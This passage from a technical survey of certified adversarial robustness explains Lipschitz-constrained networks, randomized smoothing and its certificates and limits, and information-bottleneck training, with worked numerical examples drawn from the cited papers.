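A margin of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.42 if L = 1. If the best available bound on L is 100, the same margin gives a radius of 0.0042, which barely covers a change of one brightness step (1/255, or 0.0039) in a single pixel.

A large margin doesn't make a classifier robust if the scores can change quickly. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

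### The product rule

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so L is usually an upper bound computed from the constants of the layers. If a layer h has constant L₁ and the next layer g has constant L₂, then h stretches the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most L₁, and g stretches the result by at most L₂. The constant of the whole network is therefore at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer with weights W, the constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. ReLU has constant 1, so a network with ten linear layers of spectral norm 1.6 and ReLUs between them has a bound of about 110.

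The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies two features by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has spectral norm 10, so the bound is 100. But the two layers together return every positive input unchanged, and their true constant is 1. The bound assumes that both layers stretch the same direction most.

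Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, the identity matrix, so it preserves the length of every vector. A stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and the product rule gives the same value. Most Lipschitz networks therefore use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights.

### Three ways to impose the constraint

The simplest method adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Brau and colleagues show that, with suitable step sizes, one gradient step on this penalty replaces each singular value s of W (a factor by which W stretches one of its main directions) with s(3 − s²)/2. Three steps take a value of 0.8 to 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. During training, however, each update for the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and running many correction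 steps after every update takes too much computation. The layers end up only close to orthogonal, so a certificate has to use a bound on their actual norms.

Parameterisation instead computes W from free parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

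W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is any matrix with linearly independent columns. Write P for V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Then Pᵀ = P and P² = P, so WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I. Geometrically, W reverses the part of a vector that lies along V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and

W = [0.6, −0.8; −0.8, −0.6],

with a semicolon between the rows. This matrix sends (3, 4), which has length 5, to (−1.4, −4.8), which also has length 5. Training can change V by ordinary gradient descent, and every such V gives an orthogonal W.

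A single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. Its matrix W is always symmetric, so it cannot rotate the plane by 30 degrees, although two such layers in succession can. V must have fewer columns than rows, since a square V always gives W = −I. But the formula needs no iterative approximation. Some earlier maps use a matrix exponential or a matrix square root, which programs approximate with truncated series or repeated steps, and Lai and colleagues point out that these approximations can break the orthogonality constraint.

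Convolutional layers apply the same small grid of weights (a kernel) at every position in an image. They need an extra step because orthogonalising the kernel doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues' network, BRONet, uses a Fourier transform to turn a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, then applies the formula to each of those matrices.

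The remaining approach trains W itself but changes the update rule. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it. Let G be the gradient of the loss and let S = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2, so that Sᵀ = −S. The update is

W ← W·exp(−αS),

where α is the step size. The transpose of exp(−αS) is exp(αS), which is also its inverse, so the factor is orthogonal and W stays on the manifold. In two dimensions the factor is a rotation through a small angle.

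The matrix exponential normally takes too much computation for large networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) observe that large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate. For the smallest steps they use I + A + A²/2, where A is the exponent. The resulting matrix is not exactly orthogonal. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, it lengthens every vector by about one part in ten million, so 10,000 such steps would lengthen them by about 0.1%. LipNeXt therefore replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

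Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update rule for convolution kernels, and LipNeXt avoids kernels. Hu and colleagues prove that a wrap-around convolution of a single channel (one of a layer's parallel feature maps) preserves lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the feature map and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and leaves the others in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift, and taking absolute values in some channels makes the layer nonlinear. Hu and colleagues used this design to train networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The earlier Lipschitz networks in their ImageNet comparison had fewer than 100 million.

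Averaging a classifier over random noise also gives the averaged classifier a Lipschitz bound.

### Losses that increase the margin

Even with L = 1, the certified radii are small unless training produces large margins. Certifying a radius of 36/255, a common choice for these networks, requires a margin above √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20. Training can enlarge an ordinary network's margins by multiplying all its scores by a constant. Keeping L = 1 limits this scaling, so training must eventually move the decision boundary away from the training examples to enlarge the margins further.

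GloRo, introduced by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, builds the certificate into the classifier. It adds an extra class, "abstain", whose score in the version that Brau and colleagues describe is

runner-up's score + √2·L·ε.

Suppose the two highest scores are 1.0 and 0.4, and L = 1. At ε = 0.3 the abstain score is 0.82, which is below 1.0, so the answer is certified. At ε = 0.5 the abstain score is 1.11, which is above 1.0, so the network abstains. This matches the certified radius of 0.42 for a margin of 0.6. The original construction bounds each class's score separately and adds the two bounds. If both bounds are 1, it adds 2ε to the second-highest score instead of 1.41ε, and the certified radius falls to 0.3.

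"Abstain" is never the correct label, so the usual cross-entropy loss treats it as an error. Training can reduce that error by increasing the margin or by reducing L, because L is part of the abstain score. GloRo therefore doesn't need orthogonal weights. It computes L as the product of the layers' spectral norms and lets training reduce it. (Researchers later found exploitable flaws in GloRo's published code, which do not affect the theorem.)

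Running GloRo with ε/2 also makes the classifier globally robust at ε. If two inputs within ε of each other received different classes, their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both, so their certificates would require it to have both classes.

Other losses reward larger margins directly. One earlier proposal subtracts a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy, so the loss keeps falling as any example's margin grows. But the data limit the radii. The certified balls around two images of different classes cannot overlap, so if the images are a distance D apart, their radii add up to at most D.

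Lai and colleagues designed the logit annealing loss to spread the margins more evenly. For one example it equals

−T·(1 − p)^β·log p,

where p is the probability the network gives the correct class after subtracting a fixed offset from that class's score and dividing all the scores by a temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β reduces the loss on examples that already have a comfortable margin. With β = 2, for instance, an example at p = 0.5 has 164 times the loss of one at p = 0.9, whereas under plain cross-entropy the ratio is about 7.

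They justify this loss with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the average margin loss of a network with limited capacity. To apply the theorem, they bound capacity by a quantity proportional to L times the average length of an input. A mid-grey image with 3,072 values has length about 28, so for L = 1 and a target margin near 1, the lower bound on the loss is negative and rules nothing out. The experiments give better evidence for the annealing loss. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the unlimited margin reward and 0.284 with the annealing loss. The radii varied less with the annealing loss than with the unlimited reward, but slightly more than with cross-entropy.

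### What the constraint costs in expressiveness

A network with a small global constant can still certify a given set of points. Leino and colleagues proved that if a classifier's local constants (the steepest slopes near each point) certify a finite set of points, another function classifies those points the same way and certifies all of them with its global constant. Their function grows with the distance from a boundary between the classes, so its slope is the same everywhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find a network that computes this function.

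Ordinary network architectures can represent such functions too. Eckstein (2020), in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, proved that networks with one hidden layer and a Lipschitz constant of at most L can approximate any single-output L-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a bounded set. The loss of expressiveness comes from enforcing the constant by limiting each layer's norm separately.

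*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) illustrates this with the absolute value function. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2, although |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which halves the margin.

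Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a network must be linear if every layer has spectral norm at most 1, every activation is 1-Lipschitz, non-decreasing and acts on one number at a time, and the output's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. The gradient is the product of the layers' derivatives, and no layer can lengthen it, so it must keep its full length through every layer to finish with length 1. An inactive ReLU sets its part of the gradient to zero, so in a ReLU network every unit that affects the output must be active, which makes the network linear.

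Anil and colleagues propose a replacement, GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and replaces (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the gradient's length. MaxMin can also compute |x| with layers of norm 1. The weights (1/√2, −1/√2) turn x into (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and applying the same weights again gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. Anil and colleagues proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over immediately to ℓ2, the norm used in most of these certificates.

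ReLU can still work in residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b),

which have constant at most 1 if W has spectral norm at most 1 and τ lies between 0 and 2. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer adds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) to x₁ and subtracts it from x₂. It therefore exchanges the two numbers exactly when x₂ is larger, which is MaxMin.

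Murari and colleagues use this to prove that networks of such layers can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region. Their first theorem restricts the set to networks whose overall Lipschitz constant is at most 1 but leaves the norm of the initial linear layer unconstrained, so it does not cover existing designs, which limit that norm to 1. A second theorem gives an explicit constraint for every layer and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs, but it adds more linear layers and puts no limit on depth. For several outputs, as in a classifier with more than two classes, Murari and colleagues prove only that approximating networks exist, not that these networks are 1-Lipschitz.

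### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, process sequences of elements such as words or image patches. Their attention layers replace each element with a weighted average of all the elements. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs.

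The simplest case has one number per element. The weight that element i gives to element j is proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a learned nonzero number. With a = 1 and the sequence (0, s, −s), the first element gives all three elements the same weight because it is 0, so the first output is their average, 0. If the first element increases slightly, the weights shift towards s and away from −s. The first output then rises at a rate equal to the variance of the sequence plus 1/3, or (2s² + 1)/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no constant bounds it for every s.

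Standard attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, such as images with bounded pixel values. But the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds on this constant grow with the length of the sequence and the size of its elements. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, adds to the problem because it magnifies differences more as an element's values become nearly equal.

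Kim and colleagues apply the same learned matrix to xᵢ and xⱼ, then use the negative squared distance between the results in place of the product xᵢ·xⱼ. This gives a finite constant for all inputs, but their ℓ2 bound grows with sequence length N roughly as √N·log N. For 196 image patches and a single 64-dimensional attention head whose matrices all have norm 1, the bound is about 24 for one layer and, by the product rule, more than 500 for two. LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, uses cosine similarity and a normalisation step that subtracts the average without dividing by the spread. LipsFormer's developers reported neither a constant for the whole network nor any certified accuracy, according to *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025).

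LipShiFT keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with shifts, much as LipNeXt does. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, Menon and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 63.2% for LipShiFT and 33.1% for CertViT, which keeps distance-based attention. The comparison needs some caution because they scale down LipShiFT's Lipschitz constant to account for dropout (randomly switching off units during training), an adjustment they describe as empirical.

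Keeping the Lipschitz constant small also reduces performance in language models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a transformer with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. A version that matched the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline had a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which makes the certified radius practically zero for any realistic margin.

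Work on 1-Lipschitz attention continues, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies what networks with such constraints can represent. But as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

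## Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for any classifier, whatever its architecture, by replacing it with a different one. It takes a base classifier f, such as a neural network, and defines a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

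Each coordinate of the noise η is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and σ is the same for every input. Moving x slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The probabilities therefore change gradually even where f changes its answer abruptly. The method needs to run f many times but does not need to examine its layers.

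### The radius and its proof

Let pA be the probability that f returns the most likely class, A, on a noisy copy of x, and let pB be the same probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns A for every input at an ℓ2 distance of less than R from x, where

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Earlier proofs, which used differential privacy and divergences, gave smaller radii for the same classifier.

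The proof is easiest with two classes. Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, so the noisy copies are now centred there. The proof assumes only that f returns A for a share pA of the noisy copies around x. Many classifiers meet this condition, so the proof considers the one that returns A least often around x + δ. If even that classifier returns A more than half the time there, g's answer has not changed.

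To find this worst classifier, compare how likely each point z is in the new cloud and in the old one. The ratio of the two densities is

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier returns A at the points where this ratio is lowest. They form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same share of the old cloud must leave out part of the half-space and include an equally probable part outside it. Every point it gains has a higher ratio than every point it gives up, so the exchange can only increase its share of the new cloud. This is the argument behind the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on the most powerful statistical tests.

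Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the old centre and σΦ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖ from the new one. The half-space therefore contains a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the new cloud, which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more classes, the same argument in reverse shows that the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead of it as long as ‖δ‖ < R.

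For the linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at (3, 4), noise with σ = 2 gives pA = Φ(20/(5 × 2)) = Φ(2), or about 0.977. The certified radius is 2 × 2 = 4, which is the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that the radius equals the true distance for every two-class linear classifier and every σ. They also proved that pA and pB alone cannot justify a larger radius, because a half-space classifier with those probabilities changes its prediction just beyond R.

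For a particular nonlinear network, however, R can be far smaller than the true radius. Suppose a base classifier with one input returns B for inputs between −0.6 and 0.6 and A everywhere else, and let σ = 1. At most about 45% of any input's noisy copies fall in that interval, so g returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite. But at x = 0, pA is about 0.549, so the certified radius R is only 0.12.

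### The same result as a Lipschitz bound

Salman, Yang and colleagues derived the same radius from a Lipschitz constant in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They proved that for any base classifier, the probit Φ⁻¹(p) of a smoothed class probability p has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. An input change δ can therefore lower the probit of A by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most as much. The gap between them stays positive as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is smaller than the original gap, which gives R.

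The Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise, so it doesn't grow with depth as the product of layer norms does. Using the probit also gives larger radii than using the probability itself. With σ = 0.5, the probability can change at a rate of up to 0.80 per unit of distance where p = 0.5, but only 0.35 where p = 0.9. A Lipschitz bound on the probability uses the steeper rate everywhere. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it certifies a radius of 0.50, compared with 0.64 from the probit. Its radius could not exceed 0.63 even if all the noisy copies agreed.

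### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

For a neural network, pA has no practical exact formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common class as the guess for A.
2. Run f on a fresh set of n noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how often it returns A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA from that count, using a method that gives too high a value with probability at most α.
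4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses fresh copies because a class chosen for doing well in one sample tends to look more common there than it really is. The last step assumes the worst case for the runner-up by setting pB to 1 minus the bound. This usually weakens the certificate only slightly, since a single class tends to get most of the remaining probability.

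If σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and f returns A on 90,300 of 100,000 copies, the lower bound on pA is about 0.9 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n) = 0.99993 rather than 1, because a class with probability slightly below 1 could also have won every time. The radius is then 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9, the largest any input can receive with these settings. For the linear classifier at (3, 4) with σ = 0.5, the exact pA is Φ(8), which would give the true radius of 4, but sampling certifies less than half of that. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 2.2.

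Certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on one 2018 graphics card. The runs are independent, so several processors can share them. A second procedure, PREDICT, gives no radius and needs far fewer samples. It returns the most common class if that class leads by enough and abstains otherwise. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12% of the images.

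### What the failure probability covers

For a network and input fixed before the noise is drawn, CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most α over the noise draws. If the bound on pA is correct, the certificate holds for every change to the input shorter than R, including changes chosen by an attacker who knows the network. But the attacker must not know or influence the noise draws, because the calculation assumes they are independent of the input.

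α is not the probability that a given certificate is false. If g were non-robust at every input in a batch, all the certificates returned for that batch would be false, however small α was.

The chance of at least one false certificate also grows with the number of runs. With α = 0.001, at least one false certificate can be almost certain across 10,000 non-robust inputs. Someone who runs CERTIFY 1,000 times on a single non-robust input and keeps the best result has up to a 63% chance of obtaining a false certificate. Setting α to one ten-millionth for each run keeps the chance of any false certificate in 10,000 runs below 0.001. This reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from about 1.9 to 1.8 with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples.

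Reported certified accuracy needs a similar correction, and Cohen and colleagues give a formula for it. For example, if CERTIFY returns the right class and a sufficient radius for 49% of 500 test images with α = 0.001, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least 48%, with 99.9% confidence.

The certificate applies to g, not f. In the one-input example, f returns B at x = 0, but g is certified to return A there. Even where f and g agree, f may have an adversarial example very close to x.

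A deployed system cannot run g exactly, because it has to estimate the most common class from samples. PREDICT returns a class other than g's with probability at most α, but it may abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit the abstentions with a change just shorter than R that leaves the top two classes almost tied. The certificate remains true, but PREDICT then abstains much of the time.

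### Denoising before classification

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with σ = 0.5 the added noise has a length of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. A network trained only on clean images often misclassifies images this noisy.

Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images. Salman and colleagues trained f on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network helped noticeably less. The attacks only improve the network, and the guarantee still comes from CERTIFY. Both methods require training a network for the purpose, and a larger σ lowers accuracy on clean images.

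Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, describe a version that combines an existing image classifier, trained in the ordinary way, with an existing diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step and can therefore also clean up a noisy photograph. For each sample of Gaussian noise, the system adds the noise to the input, runs the denoiser, and classifies the result.

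The proof needs no change because D followed by the classifier is itself a base classifier, and the theorem allows any function as the base classifier, including a random one, without requiring a proof about the denoiser. If the denoiser restores images badly or adds false details, the classifier's answers disagree more often, and the radius shrinks or CERTIFY abstains.

The system must add the noise before denoising the input. If it denoised first, the certified radius would apply to changes in the denoiser's output, and a small change to the original image could cause a much larger change in that output.

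*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing seems to scale to larger datasets and models than verification does, with better certified accuracy. But denoising adds computation because each sample requires running the diffusion model as well as the classifier, and Delattre and Cao give 10,000 to 100,000 samples as typical.

### Limits in high dimensions

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius. Dividing it by √d, where d is the number of input coordinates, gives the ℓ∞ radius. For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0115, or about 3/255. To reach the common target of 8/255 with σ = 0.5, f would have to return the same class on 99.975% of the noisy copies. For an ImageNet image of 150,528 values, the same ℓ2 radius guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of less than half of one brightness step.

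Higher resolution allows more noise. Cohen and colleagues consider doubling an image's width and height and having the base classifier first average each block of four pixels. Averaging halves the noise, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can both double. But √d doubles too, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

Three papers from 2020 examined whether a different noise distribution could avoid the factor of √d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, symmetric and continuous, with standard deviation σ. The certificate may use only the top two class probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and must hold for every base classifier that has them. They proved that the ℓ∞ radius is then at most

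σ/(2√2·√d) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this bound is about 5/255, so no noise of this kind could do much better than the Gaussian's 3/255. The proof uses a classifier that adds up its input's coordinates and compares the sum with thresholds. Raising every coordinate by ε raises the sum by dε, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. A change of the order of σ/√d in every coordinate is therefore enough to alter the classifier's answer.

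Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption that the coordinates are independent. They require one noise distribution to protect every base classifier at every input where the top class leads by more than a set amount. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius and lead, the noise variance must then grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in high enough dimensions the noise swamps the image. They conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives almost the best ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify.

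Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that large noise doesn't by itself prove that classification is impossible. Their theorem relies on a weak accuracy requirement instead of the size of the noise. For any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier must return a class with noticeably different probabilities when noise is added to each input. If the lead needed for a certificate is small relative to that difference, the ℓ∞ radius can be at most a constant times 1/√d. The theorem covers every noise distribution, even one that changes from input to input. It is stated for two classes but also applies to the usual certificates for more classes, which treat the top two separately.

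All three results assume that the certificate must hold for every base classifier with the observed probabilities. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that the limits come from this lack of information about the classifier, not from smoothing itself. The one-input example supports this argument. At x = 0 with σ = 1, f returned A on 54.9% of the noisy copies. If f were the worst-case half-space classifier from the proof, doubling σ would lower this to 52.4%. Instead it rises to 76%, which rules out the worst case and shows that the radius of 0.12 was too cautious.

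Ettedgui and colleagues ran a similar test, with uniform noise, on smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the probability rose as the noise widened, so the standard certificate was not tight for those images. They proved that measurements with enough different noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true radius. The extra noise only gathers information, so it doesn't change g or reduce its accuracy. But the number of distributions in their general proof grows exponentially with d, and they reduce this number only by assuming prior knowledge of the decision boundary. The √d limit therefore still holds for certificates that are practical to compute.

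### Noise that depends on the input

A single noise level σ doesn't suit every input. An image far from any decision boundary could be classified correctly under more noise and get a larger certified radius, while one near a boundary needs less noise to be classified correctly. Several methods therefore choose σ separately for each input, but the standard proof doesn't cover this, because it compares two noise distributions with the same σ.

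The certificate can fail when σ varies with the input. Suppose f returns B between −1 and 1 and A elsewhere, and the rule chooses σ = 1 at x = 0 and σ = 2 at x = 0.1. At 0, f returns B on 68% of the noisy copies, so the usual formula certifies B within a radius of 0.48. At 0.1, the noise is wider and f returns B on only 38% of the copies, so the smoothed classifier returns A. This point is inside the certified radius, so the certificate is false even when the probabilities are computed exactly.

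A valid method must keep σ constant over the ball it certifies, or limit how fast σ can change and use a proof that allows for different noise levels. The second option allows very little variation in high dimensions. With d = 3,072 and σ = 0.5, the length of the noise is almost always within about 1 of 27.7. At σ = 0.52 the typical length is 28.8, so a classifier could usually tell the two noise levels apart by length alone and answer differently for each. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2022 proof that input-dependent smoothing also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. It proposes smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces and deriving an ℓ2 certificate for the original image from the results.

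### Reducing the number of samples

Many inputs don't need 100,000 samples. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the lower bound on pA only has to exceed Φ(1), or 0.841, and 40 samples that all agree are enough at α = 0.001. *RRISE* (2026) describes two ways to exploit this: stopping once the estimate is good enough, and giving easy inputs a smaller budget. Checking an ordinary confidence bound after every batch and stopping when it looks favourable can push the error probability above α, because each check is another chance for the bound to be wrong. Confidence sequences avoid this by using bounds that hold at all stopping times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α.

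Another way to reduce the number of samples is to accept a smaller radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier method that searches for the fewest samples that keep the loss of radius within a chosen limit. With σ = 0.5, cutting the samples from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the largest possible radius from 1.9 to 1.2. For an input where f returns A on 90.3% of the copies, the radius falls only from 0.64 to just under 0.57.

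*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with an analytic calculation in the low-dimensional space of class probabilities. It reports almost ten times less computation per input on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, without training on noisy images. It also states that the method preserves the formal guarantee. The radius of Cohen and colleagues applies only if the calculation yields a true lower bound on pA, so an accurate estimate without a bound on its error would not be enough.

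Predicting the certificate saves the most computation. *RRISE* trains a surrogate model to estimate the class probabilities under noise, then uses conformal calibration to turn the estimates into conservative radii. Conformal calibration measures a model's errors on held-out examples and adds a safety margin large enough to cover all but a chosen share of them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also calibrates a low-compute proxy against a full certificate, which it still uses in some cases.

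The proxy's guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs drawn from the same population as the calibration examples. If the permitted error is 1%, about one input in a hundred may receive too large a radius, and rerunning the proxy on that input will not correct the error. CERTIFY's error probability, by contrast, applies to each input separately. An attacker who can choose which inputs to submit could look for those on which the proxy fails, and the marginal guarantee does not limit the error rate on inputs chosen this way.

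## Training with information measures

Some training methods use noise or a penalty to limit how much information a network keeps about its input, in the hope that a network that ignores most of an image gives an attacker less to exploit. Some of these networks are harder to fool, but the training does not by itself provide a certificate, because it limits averages over a population of inputs and a certificate must hold for every allowed change to a single input.

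### Mutual information and divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z)·log(P(z)/Q(z)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes z. It is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The order of the distributions matters. From a coin that lands heads 90% of the time to a fair coin, the divergence is 0.53 bits, but in the other direction it is 0.74 bits.

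The mutual information I(X;Z) is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of X and Z to the distribution they would have if they were independent. It measures how much, on average, one learns about either variable by observing the other. If a label Y is a fair coin flip and Z copies it correctly 90% of the time, I(Y;Z) is 0.53 bits. A perfect copy gives 1 bit, which equals the entropy H(Y), the average information needed to specify Y.

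The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on Y only through X, then I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing X cannot add information about Y. Similarly, passing samples from P and Q through the same function, random or not, cannot increase the divergence between them. So once noise has made two similar images hard to tell apart, no network that receives only the noisy images can make them easier to tell apart.

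### The information bottleneck

In 1999, Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck as a way to learn a useful summary of data. An encoder turns the input X into a representation Z, possibly at random, and training maximises

I(Z;Y) − β·I(Z;X).

The first term rewards information about the label Y and the second penalises information about the input. The number β ≥ 0 sets the balance between them.

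Exact values of these terms are out of reach for most networks, so Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with bounds. They train a decoder q(y|z) to predict the label from Z. Since a KL divergence is never negative, I(Z;Y) is at least H(Y) plus the average of log q(y|z), and H(Y) is fixed. They also choose a reference distribution r(z), and for the same reason I(Z;X) is at most the average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)), where p(z|x) is the distribution of Z for input x. Training then minimises the average over examples of

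−log q(y|z) + β·KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)).

In the experiments, the encoder outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each coordinate of Z, and r is a standard normal distribution. Each coordinate adds (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)/2 nats to the divergence. A coordinate with m = 0 and s = 1 for every input adds nothing and carries no information, while one with m = 2 and s = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats.

On handwritten digits, this training gave an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came when the bound on I(Z;X) was roughly 10 to 100 bits. The error rose steeply above β = 0.01, because Z then carried less than log₂10, or 3.3 bits, too little to distinguish ten digits. Alemi and colleagues also report greater resistance to adversarial attacks. Their intuition, which they do not prove, is that small, peculiar changes to an image are less likely to pass through the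 encoder because it maps each image to a distribution instead of a single point.

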